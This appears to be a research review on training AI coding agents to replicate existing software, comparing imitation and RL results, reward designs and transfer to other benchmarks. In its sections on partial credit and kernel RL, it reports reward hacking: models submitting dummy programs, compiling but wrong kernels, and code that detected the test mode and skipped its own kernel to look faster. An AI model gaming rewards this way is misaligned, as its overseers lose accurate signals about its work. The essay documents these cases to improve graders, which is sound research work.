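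Trainers could move on to larger programs, but these are scarce. Only 5 of ProgramGym's 1,648 tasks count as hard. Trainers could instead make programs they already use harder to rebuild, by withholding the documentation, limiting how often the agent can run the original, or requiring the copy to match its speed. Limiting runs looks the most promising because it would reward agents for choosing informative experiments. But it would also give agents more reason to rely on remembered source code, so it would work best with programs the model hasn't seen.

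## Training on the grades, and the gains on replication itself

Trainers can use replication tasks in three ways. They can record a stronger model's attempts and train a student model to imitate every attempt that finished properly. They can grade those attempts and have the student imitate only the ones that scored well. Or they can let the student make its own attempts and use the scores as the reward in RL, as in the 2025 proposal. Only imitation has public results on whole programs, since the public RL results are on much smaller pieces of code.

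### Imitation, with and without grades

In MindForge and ProgramGym, SFT trained the student to imitate only the teacher's reasoning and commands. The student sees the computer's replies but doesn't learn to predict them.

Training on trajectories works without a grader. In MindForge, Chen and colleagues chose not to select trajectories by test results because they saw no clear threshold for success. Passing 60 percent of the tests would be poor for a copy of gron but remarkable for a copy of FFmpeg, so a single threshold would fill the training set with easy programs. A trainer could instead keep the best attempt at each program, though some of those would still be bad copies.

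*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) shows how much a filter can remove. Its pipeline, RepoFactory, turned Python projects into 10,159 tasks in which an agent rebuilds the project from a written specification. A teacher model, Qwen3.8-Max, attempted each task five times. Removing the low-scoring attempts left 10,947 training examples from 5,577 tasks, so 45 percent of the tasks contributed nothing. The teacher got full marks on 13.4 percent of attempts in the largest fifth of projects, compared with 23.0 percent in the smallest fifth. A strict filter therefore tends to discard the long tasks that make replication attractive.

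Filtered imitation is closely related to RL. Suppose the attempts come from the student itself, and each one gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The simplest RL algorithm then makes every successful attempt more likely and ignores the failures, which is the same as SFT on the successes. In practice, RL also keeps collecting new attempts from the improved model, and most versions make the model's worse attempts less likely.

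A student model can learn things from a teacher model that it would never have tried itself, but only if the teacher is the better model. A lab training the best model in the world has no such teacher. Results from imitation are therefore better evidence about how to improve small models than about Barnett and colleagues' forecast.

### MindForge's gain and its token use

MindForge had 1,001 trajectories from its teacher model, GLM-5.2, and 973 were short enough to train on. Before training, Chen and colleagues repaired some of them by deleting malformed tool calls and having GLM-5.2 rewrite any later reasoning that referred to those mistakes. They left the remaining commands and the computer's output unchanged.

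The student was Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. Training raised its average pass rate on ProgramBench from 37.98 to 49.51 percent, which closed 43 percent of the gap to its teacher's 64.60 percent. It improved on 152 of the 200 programs and did worse on 43. Chen and colleagues ran each model only once on this benchmark, but a split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The original programs contributed to this gain because the teacher could run them to see how they behaved, but the grader contributed nothing. So MindForge is good evidence that learning from a capable agent's work rebuilding software helps a weaker agent, but it doesn't show how much automatic grades would add.

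The trained model also uses far more computation. It averaged 58.2 million tokens per program, 5.7 times the 10.1 million it used before training. The amount it wrote probably grew by less than that. Tool calls rose from 174 to 373 per program, and the longest prompt grew from about 115,000 tokens to 262,000. An agent normally rereads the conversation before each call, so if the totals include that rereading, twice as many calls on conversations twice as long would account for most of the increase.

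Some of the improvement may come from the trained model working longer before it stops. Lyu and colleagues got much better copies of three hard programs without any training, by telling agents to continue whenever they stopped. The MindForge comparison ends each run when the model stops, so we can't tell how many of the 11.5 points the original Qwen model would have gained if told to continue.

The training seems to have done more than make the model work longer. The trained model's commands failed slightly less often (9.35 percent, down from 10.98), and it followed 50.1 percent of its reasoning steps with a change to its code, up from 27.8 percent. Its exploration also reached 58.4 percent of the original programs' code, up from 49.3 percent. The wider exploration seems the most important change, because agents lose so many points on behaviour they never looked at. But a model that works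 longer will usually explore more too, so even this gain may come partly from the longer work.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that the student became more thorough than its teacher, GLM-5.2, which averaged only 187 tool calls. I would discount that comparison even if the average covered all of the teacher's attempts. It covers only trajectories that fit within a length limit, so GLM-5.2's typical attempt may be longer.

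### ProgramGym's gain, and a scaffold that makes it nearly disappear

For ProgramGym, Yang and colleagues did use the grades, filtering their teacher's attempts by pass rate. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted the 1,648 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming agents. Claude Code condenses a conversation when it grows too long, and the researchers counted each stretch between condensations as a separate trajectory, for a total of 64,505, or about 39 per task. A pass rate measures only the finished program, so the filter can't distinguish stretches where the teacher worked well from those where it wasted time.

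They trained Qwen3.8-27B on these trajectories and tested it on ProgramBench in two scaffolds, Claude Code and their own Program-Agent:

| Result on ProgramBench | Claude Code, before training | Claude Code, after training | Program-Agent, before training | Program-Agent, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 34.87% | 42.84% | 55.71% | 56.25% |
| Programs with at least 50% of tests passed | 40.5% | 43.5% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
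| At least 75% | 18.0% | 9.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| At least 95% (almost resolved) | 3.5% | 1.5% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| All tests (resolved) | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In Claude Code, training raised the average score by 8 points but made good copies rarer. The number of almost resolved programs fell from 7 to 3, which could be chance, but the number passing at least 75 percent of tests fell from 36 to 19, which is less likely to be chance. The average must have risen because the weaker copies improved.

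Yang and colleagues conclude that training helps more programs work partially but doesn't reliably improve the best copies. They don't establish why. The student may have learned to avoid total failures, such as code that doesn't compile, while also learning to stop at about the level of completeness its teacher usually reached. The average alone doesn't reveal the lack of reliable improvement in the best copies, which a proposal that values persistence over "good enough" work should count as a serious shortcoming.

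Program-Agent improved the untrained model by 20.8 points, far more than training did. It divides the job into separate sessions. An analyst explores the original program and writes down its behaviour. An implementer then writes the code from those notes, without access to the original. A reviewer runs both programs and lists the differences for the implementer to fix, and this repeats for up to five rounds of implementation.

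The repeated review seems to matter most. With one round of review, the trained model passed 43.5 percent of tests, about the same as in Claude Code. It passed 54.1 percent with three rounds and 56.3 percent with five.

Once the model had this scaffold, training added only 0.54 points to the average, and the share of good copies still fell. The most likely explanation is that the training and the scaffold correct some of the same faults, such as submitting a copy without comparing it closely to the original. The teacher needed less of this help, and Program-Agent raised its pass rate by only 1.3 points, from 57.7 to 59.0 percent.

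This result is discouraging for training, but the student learned from trajectories that the teacher produced in Claude Code. Trajectories from Program-Agent might instead have taught it to write better notes and reviews, which might have made the gain on top of the scaffold larger.

### Why the two gains aren't comparable

It is tempting to compare MindForge's 11.5 points with ProgramGym's 8 and conclude that filtering by grade does harm. Almost everything else differed too:

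- The students were different models. Qwen3.8-27B has the higher version number but started 3 points lower, probably because of the test conditions.
- Chen and colleagues tested their models in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, and Yang and colleagues used Claude Code. Program-Agent's results show that a scaffold can matter more than training.
- MindForge's teacher passed 64.6 percent of ProgramBench's tests, and ProgramGym's passed 57.7 percent.
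- MindForge's student went through 973 complete trajectories eight times. ProgramGym's went through 64,505 partial ones twice.

Yang and colleagues say they couldn't make a matched comparison because the MindForge group hadn't released its environments or trajectories. To measure how much the grades help, someone would have to train two copies of a model on attempts from the same teacher set, one on a random selection and the other on an equally large selection with high pass rates, and test both in the same scaffold. ProgramGym's data would suit this experiment because it comes with tests.

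Training on tasks with a written specification has produced a larger gain than either of these, though on a different benchmark. *From Repositories to Training Environments* reports that training on RepoFactory's filtered trajectories raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 23.8 to 46.4 percent on NL2Repo-Bench, whose tasks have the same form as the training tasks. The teacher scored 55.9 percent. The student reached 36.5 percent with 3,000 tasks, and adding the other 2,577 raised its score by about 10 more points. The gain per task was nearly the same for both sets, which supports the case for collecting many more programs.

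RepoFactory also has an agent revise the original project, its specification and its tests together to make the project larger or its functions more interdependent. RepoFactory measures interdependence as the share of function pairs in which calling one function can lead to a call of the other. It keeps a revision only if size or interdependence increases, the revised project still passes every test and an empty workspace scores zero. The model trained without these revisions reached 41.3 percent instead of 46.4. Revision also lets some projects pass checks they would otherwise fail, so part of the difference may come from having more usable tasks. Trainers may still be able to use revision to produce some of the long, interconnected programs that are scarce on GitHub.

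### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, weights each attempt at a task by its *advantage* over the other attempts in its group:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

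Suppose the reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, and each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability q. All of them succeed with probability q^G, and all of them fail with probability (1−q)^G. The chance that the group gives no signal is therefore

q^G + (1−q)^G.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, work this out for groups of 8. If the model succeeds 10 percent of the time, 43 percent of groups are useless. At 5 percent, it is 66 percent. The same formula shows how far larger groups help:

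| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |

Groups of 64 take eight times as much computation as groups of 8, and they stop helping once success is rare enough. Small models succeed on whole programs far too rarely for them to help. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B, running in Claude Code, passed every test on just one of ProgramBench's 200 programs. Its chance of a perfect copy must be close to zero on most of the others, so an all-or-nothing reward would waste nearly all the computation.

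### What partial credit restores, and what it distorts

Using the pass rate as the reward restores the training signal, so the model can learn from a whole group of attempts even when none passes every test. If eight attempts pass 30, 35, 40, 40, 45, 45, 50 and 55 percent of the tests, an all-or-nothing reward would give them all the same score. With partial credit, the average is 42.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so the best attempt has an advantage of 1.67 and the worst has −1.67.

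Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it can give a tiny difference in score as much weight as a large one. If seven attempts pass 160 tests and one passes 161, the one that passes 161 gets an advantage of about 2.6. It would get the same advantage if it were a perfect copy and the other seven had scored zero. A lucky guess about one error message can therefore change the model as much as a complete success. RLOO, another algorithm, compares each score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences in score have small effects.

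Partial credit also gives the most reward for the features that the most tests cover. Suppose an agent with an hour left can either add an option that 30 of 400 tests use or fix a rare error that 2 tests detect. The option is worth 7.5 percentage points and the fix 0.5, even if the error destroys data. Early on, it is sensible to do the widely tested features first. Later, only the rare cases remain, and if the attempts in a group also differ on larger features, half a point for a rare case hardly affects which attempts the algorithm favours.

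Researchers have tried to correct this. *Beyond Binary* (2026) points out that the ordinary pass rate gives every test equal weight although some are much harder, and proposes different weights. *RefineRL* (2026) sets the reward to the square of the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure, so going from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.11 and going from 90 to 100 percent adds 0.19. Stopping at the first failure would be a poor rule for whole programs, because their tests cover unrelated features in no natural order, but a trainer could square the overall pass rate instead. Squaring would have little effect in GRPO if all the attempts had similar scores. Over a narrow range it mainly scales the differences between scores, and GRPO cancels that scaling when it divides by the standard deviation.

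Giving difficult tests extra weight is risky in replication. Some tests are difficult because they depend on an incidental detail of the original software, such as the last digit of a rounded number, and the extra weight would push the model to spend more effort on them.

The best controlled comparison found little lasting benefit from partial credit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three small models on 3,521 short programming problems, making 16 attempts at each problem in a batch. With their main model and GRPO, partial credit led to faster progress at first, but the advantage faded. By the end, the model solved 40.9 percent of new problems on a single attempt with partial credit and 40.6 percent without it. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 55.6 percent with partial credit and 57.6 percent without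 it. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing later.

The problem, Li and colleagues found, was that a higher pass rate often didn't mean a program was closer to being correct. A crude brute-force solution can pass most of the tests for a contest problem, while a sound solution with one small mistake can fail many. Training on groups with such scores pulled the model in conflicting directions. A lack of signal wasn't the cause, since most of the useful groups contained at least three different scores.

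Their result probably doesn't fully carry over to whole programs. The models could solve about three quarters of the training problems at least once, so an all-or-nothing reward already gave them plenty to learn from. Also, the tests for a contest problem all check one function, whereas the tests for a tool like gomplate check many, so a copy that gets more functions right has made real progress. The warning seems most relevant near the end of the job, when a copy passes most tests and fixing the remaining failures may require a redesign.

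Partial credit is much more dangerous when it rewards something other than correct behaviour. In *Agnostics* (2025), a model writing programs in Lua received a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. It learned to collect this reward, often by submitting a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed fixed text such as "0", and it solved fewer problems as a result. ProgramGym's rule against tests that a dummy program can pass should prevent this in replication, because a program that does nothing useful earns no credit.

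Mehta and colleagues, at the data company Surge AI, give agents partial credit for changes to existing software, but only if everything that used to work still does. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 new requirements scores 0.25, but one that satisfies all 12 and breaks a single existing behaviour scores 0. They trained a large model this way, and it improved on all six benchmarks they tried. A new copy has no earlier behaviour to protect, but a trainer could apply the same condition to tasks that start from a half-finished copy.

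Even a well-designed score doesn't indicate which of an agent's hundreds of commands helped. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists this problem among the main obstacles to RL on long tasks, along with rare rewards, unreliable environments and models that adapt too closely to one scaffold.

### RL with a reference implementation as the grader

Several groups have run RL in which existing code determines the correct output, but on far smaller tasks. Most of these tasks involve GPU kernels, short programs that do one calculation on a graphics processor. The model is given a working version, usually written with the machine-learning library PyTorch, and has to write a faster one. The original provides the correct answers and the time to beat.

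In *Kevin* (2025), the grader runs the new kernel and the reference on random inputs. An incorrect kernel scores zero, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus the reference's running time divided by its own, so a correct kernel that is twice as fast scores 2.3. *Kevin* also tried giving credit for code that only compiled or ran, but the model began to produce kernels that compiled and gave wrong results, much as in *Agnostics*.

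*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) combines rewards for correctness and speed. Incorrect kernels get a penalty that depends on their pass rate, and only kernels that pass every test can earn a speed reward. That reward stops growing at a 16-fold speedup so that a few extreme results don't dominate training.

Rewarding speed encourages shortcuts. In *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a model wrote code that checked which mode it was running in and skipped its own kernel, making the code look faster than it was. The grader now rejects any program that never runs a newly written kernel. *MusaCoder* (2026) gives no positive reward to code that falls back on PyTorch for the calculation, which is equivalent to calling the original program when rebuilding software.

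RL can produce large gains in this setting. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that RL raised the share of correct kernels by 33.3 percentage points over the ordinary GPT-5. Average speed relative to the baseline improved only from 0.73 to 0.81, partly because the reward gave speed little weight. One objection to replication is that few people need an exact copy of software they already have. Kernel writing avoids this objection because a faster copy is useful in itself.

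Translating a program is closer to rebuilding it. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to translate C code into Rust and grades the result on tests derived from the original code. Code that compiles earns a reward equal to the fraction of tests it passes, or −1 if it passes none. Because test results alone gave too little feedback, the researchers added a second reward from a model trained to judge the reasoning behind the translation. This provides more feedback, but makes the grading somewhat less objective than relying only on tests derived from the original.

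*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) trains a model to repair a faulty program rather than write one from scratch. The model sees one test that the program fails and earns a reward of 1 if its repair matches a reference solution on that test without breaking any test that passed before. Trainers could create similar tasks from unfinished copies of larger programs. Attempts would be short and succeed fairly often, so even an all-or-nothing reward would give a useful signal, but the model wouldn't practice designing a whole program.

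### Whole programs

We know of no published large RL run on whole-program replication, and of no lab that has said it trains on replication tasks. This is weak evidence about what labs do, because they disclose little about their training data. But it means there is no direct public test of Barnett and colleagues' central prediction that RL on replication tasks would become the next stage of AI training.

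The materials for one exist. ProgramGym has hidden tests for every program, although its creators used them only to select trajectories. *Zero2Repo* (2026) offers tasks in which an agent builds a complete project from a specification, and presents the hidden tests as a ready-made reward for RL. That reward is all-or-nothing, so the strongest agent, which solved 15 of 17 tasks, would have earned nothing on the other two even though it passed at least 96 percent of their tests.

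Cost is an obstacle, but probably not a decisive one. Eight attempts at each of ProgramGym's 1,648 tasks would be about 13,200 attempts. If each used as many tokens as MindForge's trained model does on ProgramBench, the run would need about 770 billion tokens, more than five times as many as building the environments took. That would cost $770,000 at the $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, and probably less, since tokens the model rereads are cheaper than tokens it writes. A large lab could easily afford this, though a university group would struggle to.

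## Transfer to other programming work

Replication training is useful mainly if the skill carries over to other programming. The broadest test is in MindForge, where Chen and colleagues trained a model on recordings of a stronger model rebuilding programs, then tested it on seven benchmarks not used in its training. It improved on all seven. Replication may not be the reason, because almost any training on a stronger model's work might have helped.

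### MindForge on seven other benchmarks

The benchmark most similar to the training is RepoZero-C2Rust, in which an agent rebuilds C or C++ code in Rust and must match every hidden output. MindForge's training raised the success rate from 47 to 78 percent. When Zhang and colleagues released RepoZero, the strongest agents scored 30 to 55 percent.

In NL2Repo-Bench, the agent again builds a whole project, but it works from a long written specification and has no original program to run. Chen and colleagues used the benchmark both with and without giving the agent the project's tests.

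In the other five benchmarks, the agent changes existing software. It adds features in DeepSWE and FeatBench, and resolves issues (bug reports and requests filed on GitHub) in the three versions of SWE-bench. According to *SERA* (2026), the agent has solved a task if tests that used to fail now pass and no test that used to pass has broken.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Before training | After training | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
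|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoZero-C2Rust | Rebuilds C or C++ code in Rust | 47.00% | 78.00% | 23.9 to 38.1 |
| NL2Repo-Bench, with tests | Writes a Python library from a specification | 61.27% | 71.97% | 4.1 to 17.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench, without tests | Does the same without seeing the tests | 18.92% | 23.48% | 0.2 to 8.9 |
| DeepSWE | Adds large features to existing projects | 1.76% | 15.92% | 7.1 to 21.2 |
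| FeatBench | Adds features described in ordinary language | 50.10% | 55.05% | 0.2 to 9.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Resolves issues that need changes to several files | 45.41% | 51.34% | 4.0 to 7.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Resolves issues in several programming languages | 62.55% | 67.77% | 2.1 to 8.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolves issues in popular Python projects, checked by people for solvability | 68.80% | 73.84% | 2.7 to 6.9 |

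The gain is largest on the benchmark most like replication and is about 5 points on FeatBench and the SWE-bench versions. DeepSWE is the exception. Its reference solutions add 668 lines on average, according to Mehta and colleagues, so a model that tends to stop early will fail most of the tasks. MindForge's training made the model work for much longer. The ninefold improvement also starts from a low base, because the untrained model solved only 2 of the 113 tasks. The trained model solved 18, but neither of those 2.

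On NL2Repo-Bench, the trained model gains 10.7 points with tests and 4.6 without them, but the gain without tests is proportionally larger (24 percent against 17). The larger point gain with tests fits the training, since a model that has practised comparing its program with a running original should benefit most when it has tests to compare against. The proportional gain is larger without tests because the untrained model scored so low there, and neither measure is clearly the right one.

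Practice in particular languages doesn't explain all of the gains. Nearly all of MindForge's training programs are in Go, Rust, C or C++, while NL2Repo-Bench and SWE-bench Verified use Python. On RepoZero-C2Rust, however, familiarity with Rust may account for some of the 31-point gain, since 38 percent of the training programs are in Rust.

Chen and colleagues ran each model once on RepoZero, NL2Repo-Bench and DeepSWE, and three times on the other benchmarks. All the gains remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though FeatBench's only narrowly (p = 0.033). The significance tests account for the choice of tasks in each benchmark but not for variation between training runs, and Chen and colleagues trained only one model, with one random seed. A single benchmark run can also be off by several points. For example, Mehta and colleagues got 26.5 percent on DeepSWE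 from a model that scores 31.0 percent on the public leaderboard with the same scaffold.

Overlap between training and test projects explains very little of the trained model's improvement. Five of MindForge's 562 training projects also appear in the benchmarks, accounting for 3 DeepSWE tasks and 14 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks. Both models failed all three DeepSWE tasks. Of the 14 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks, the untrained model solved 11 and the trained model solved 12. That one extra task adds about 0.3 points to the trained model's score on the 300-task benchmark.

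### How the model's behaviour changed

Chen and colleagues argue that rebuilding a program exercises every stage of software development, whereas fixing an issue starts from someone else's design. In their teacher's trajectories, 87 percent contain explicit planning before the first edit and 63 percent contain an edit soon after a failed build or test. A student could therefore learn to repair bugs from these trajectories, even though nobody gave the teacher a bug to repair.

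Training made the model quicker to act on failures. After a failed command, its next action was an edit to its own code 48.8 percent of the time, up from 31.8 percent before training. The teacher's rate was 64.0 percent.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the untrained model was rebuilding Dropbear, a small program for secure remote logins, and noticed that its version's help text differed from the original's. Six turns later it named the function at fault and wrote that it would fix it, but then ran the same help command again. It took 29 actions without editing anything, 16 of them repeats of that command, before it made the change. The trained model found a similar difference in another program's help text, edited the code in its next action and matched the original five actions later.

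Chen and colleagues caution that looking again before editing is often sensible, so a higher rate isn't always better. They measured these habits on ProgramBench. The same habits plausibly raised the scores on SWE-bench, but they don't report the corresponding figures. They also acknowledge that finding many kinds of activity in the teacher's trajectories doesn't show that those activities caused the gains elsewhere.

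### Other explanations for the gains

The student may have improved because it imitated a stronger model, regardless of the task that model was working on. The teacher, GLM-5.2, is much better than the student at ordinary issue fixing. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists the teacher's scores as 82.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 62.1 on Pro and 74.5 on Multilingual. By those figures, the student closed 36 to 44 percent of the gap to its teacher on each of these three benchmarks. It closed 43 percent on ProgramBench, the benchmark it had trained for.

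If the training had mainly taught replication, the student should have closed much more of the gap to its teacher on ProgramBench than on the other benchmarks. It closed similar shares on most of them, which looks more like general imitation. These figures are rough because the teacher's scores come from different test conditions. NL2Repo-Bench is an exception, since the student closed only about 15 percent of the gap there without tests.

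The model may also just be working longer. Its token use rose 5.7-fold on ProgramBench, and Chen and colleagues don't report the increase for the other seven benchmarks. With ProgramGym, Yang and colleagues found that training added almost nothing when the scaffold included repeated rounds of review. A similar scaffold, or just an instruction to keep working, might have given the untrained MindForge model some of the same gains on DeepSWE.

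Chen and colleagues also used one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, to record the teacher and test the student, so the student was tested with the same tools it had been trained on. The scaffold can greatly affect scores. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the model GLM-5 solved 38.5 percent of RepoZero-C2Rust in mini-SWE-agent but 23.5 percent in another scaffold.

Chen and colleagues did not run two controls that would help to separate these explanations. One is to train a student on GLM-5.2's attempts at some other kind of long task. The other is to make an untrained model use as many tokens as the trained one.

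### Rebuilding tasks against issue-fixing tasks

*From Repositories to Training Environments* comes closest to the first control. It trained seven copies of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on trajectories from the same teacher. One copy learned from RepoFactory, in which the teacher rebuilt projects from specifications. The other six each learned from a public collection of issue-fixing or bug-fixing tasks. Every collection supplied about 11,000 trajectories, and all the models were tested in Claude Code.

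| Benchmark | Untrained | After training on issue-fixing tasks (range of six models) | After training on RepoFactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 23.8% | 22.6–25.2% | 46.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | 56.2–68.8% | 72.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 42.4% | 36.8–42.0% | 47.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 59.7% | 51.3–59.7% | 61.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (varied command-line work) | 33.7% | 29.2–37.1% | 40.5% |

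The model trained on rebuilding scored highest on every benchmark, including those for fixing issues. All the models compared were trained with the same teacher model, so imitating a strong model isn't enough to produce these gains.

The issue-fixing models' poor results weaken this comparison. Five of the six got worse at SWE-bench Verified and all six got worse at SWE-bench Pro, which good issue-fixing data should not cause. Perhaps Qwen3.5 had already had so much of this training that imitating another model's behavior only disrupted its own, or perhaps the training settings suited RepoFactory's data better. Either way, RepoFactory's lead over these six models is less impressive than a lead over a single strong model would be.

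The researchers also matched the number of trajectories but not their length. Rebuilding a project usually takes more steps than fixing an issue, so the RepoFactory model probably trained on more tokens.

One of their smaller experiments suggests that trajectory length isn't the only thing that affects how well training works. They revised 1,000 tasks to make the functions in each project depend more on one another, and trained on 2,000 trajectories at each of four stages. The score on NL2Repo-Bench rose from 30.2 percent at the first stage to 32.5 percent at the last, although the trajectories were shorter by then and contained slightly fewer tokens to learn from. But the score fluctuated between those stages, and 2.3 points is a small gain on a benchmark of 104 tasks.

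The programming languages used in training may limit how far the skill transfers. RepoFactory consists mainly of Python projects, and its model gained 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified but 1.3 on Multilingual. MindForge's training covered several languages and produced gains of about 5 points on both benchmarks.

Transfer also works in the other direction, from issue fixing to building whole projects. *DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two models built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, one trained on issue fixing and the other on whole projects. On NL2Repo-Bench, issue fixing raised the score from 4.3 to 18.3 percent, and whole-project training raised it to 23.0. Issue fixing therefore produced three quarters of the gain from whole-project training, without any practice at building a project. On a second benchmark, where agents write a project from its documentation, issue fixing raised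 the score from 5.8 to 29.2 percent, and whole-project training raised it to 47.2.

This seems to contradict the RepoFactory comparison, in which issue-fixing data barely changed NL2Repo-Bench scores. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. A model that scores 4.3 percent may still be learning to use its tools and keep a long job on track, skills it can practise on almost any task. Qwen3.5 started at 23.8 percent and presumably already had those skills, so further progress may have required practice at building whole projects.

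Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 11,000 whole-project trajectories, which raised its NL2Repo-Bench score by only 3.6 points. Training the same model on a similar number of RepoFactory trajectories raised its score by 22.6 points. In both cases, the model learned from a teacher model that rebuilt mainly Python projects from written descriptions. But RepoFactory's teacher scored higher on this benchmark (55.9 percent against 38.5), and the two groups used different scaffolds and length limits. Since the gain can vary sixfold even when the kind of task is nearly the same, a difference in gain between two kinds of task means little unless everything else matches.

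### Surge AI's gains without replication tasks

Mehta and colleagues, at Surge AI, got broad gains from RL without a teacher or replication. Experts wrote all 1,700 training tasks. In 1,000, the agent makes a specified change to an existing project, and in the other 700 it works in a command-line environment to produce something that hidden checks inspect. On existing projects, the agent gets partial credit only if everything that used to work still does. The command-line tasks have no existing behaviour to protect, so their reward is just the average score on the checks.

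They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion weights, for about one pass through the tasks:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Before RL | After RL | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Resolves issues across several files | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | Adds large features | 31.0% | 43.4% | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Solves hard command-line tasks, from security to data science | 67.4% | 82.0% | 0.028 |
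| Terminal-Bench 3 | Solves longer and harder command-line tasks | 1.4% | 12.1% | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Solves a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Builds complete systems over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.089 |

Each score after training comes from a single run, and three of the six gains are not statistically significant on their own at the usual 0.05 level. But when the benchmarks are pooled, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

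SWE-Marathon is the most relevant here because its 20 tasks include reproductions of code libraries and clones of products, some of which experts estimate would take a person 400 hours. The model went from solving 1 task to solving 5. At least one of the newly solved tasks resembles replication, since it required writing a decompressor for Zstandard, an existing compression format. Mehta and colleagues don't break the results down by type of task, and the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from −3 to 42 percentage points. The result is therefore only weak evidence that training on ordinary programming helps with rebuilding software, though it agrees with Zhao and colleagues' findings.

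Extra work per task is a less likely explanation for these gains than for MindForge's, because the median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

Before RL, the model usually came close. Its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature. Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training and describe four ways in which the earlier ones went wrong:

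- The model lost a requirement. A task listed 20 of them, including two functions that had to belong to a particular object. The model wrote both functions but put them elsewhere, and failed 16 of 137 tests.
- It tested only what it had built. Asked to support default values in both named and unnamed functions, it handled the unnamed kind and wrote tests for that kind alone.
- It broke something that already worked. Told to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, it deleted two components that it was supposed to keep.
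- It checked its work against a false assumption. It treated a two-dimensional physics problem as one-dimensional, then tested its solution with data that made the same mistake.

After training, the model avoided these errors on the same tasks. But Mehta and colleagues focused on tasks it had newly solved, where improvement was guaranteed, and they don't say how common each error was overall.

Surge AI sells tasks like these, so it has a commercial interest in this result, as Mechanize does in replication. The study had no comparison group trained on cheaper tasks, so it doesn't show that experts needed to write the tasks.

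### Whether replication is needed

Surge AI's result makes it hard to argue that a model needs replication tasks to improve at programming in general. The gains are similar on SWE-bench Pro, the only benchmark all three groups used: 5.9 points for MindForge, 5.2 for RepoFactory and 4.7 for Surge AI. Mehta and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised another model's score from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. The models and methods differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but a gain of 5 or 6 points on this benchmark isn't evidence of a benefit specific to replication.

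Replication may still be cheaper. 1,700 expert-written tasks would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain report. The same number of replication tasks would cost about $141,000 at the $83 per task estimated earlier for ProgramGym, although the cost of computation would make the difference matter less.

The two kinds of task also seem to train different habits. Hidden tests of a rebuilt program, like Surge AI's, penalise lost requirements and narrow testing. But an agent that starts from an empty folder has no existing behaviour to break, and it can check its work against the original instead of finding other evidence that it is right. Restoring missing features to a working application, as in ProgramDistill, would add practice at protecting existing behaviour. A mixture of tasks therefore looks more promising than replication alone.

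### The missing experiment

To find out what replication adds, researchers would train some copies of a model to rebuild programs and others to fix issues. They would keep everything else the same, including the teacher or RL algorithm.

The issue-fixing and replication groups should also use the same programs. SWE-smith, one of the collections in the RepoFactory comparison, creates tasks by planting faults in existing code. Researchers could create the issue-fixing tasks the same way from MindForge's 562 programs. Any difference in the results would then be due to the task and not to the choice of projects or languages.

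Both groups need the same number of training tokens. MindForge's 973 trajectories contain about 170 million. Chen and colleagues note that about 95 percent of trajectories in earlier issue-fixing collections fit within 32,000 tokens, so the issue-fixing group would need at least about 5,000 trajectories to match. The groups would then differ in the number and length of their attempts. A third group could work on long tasks that don't involve rebuilding, such as adding the large features in DeepSWE, to separate the effect of length from that of rebuilding.

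The tests also need to give every model the same token budget and include an untrained model that the scaffold prompts to continue whenever it stops early. Testing in at least one unfamiliar scaffold would show how much of the gain depends on knowing the tools.

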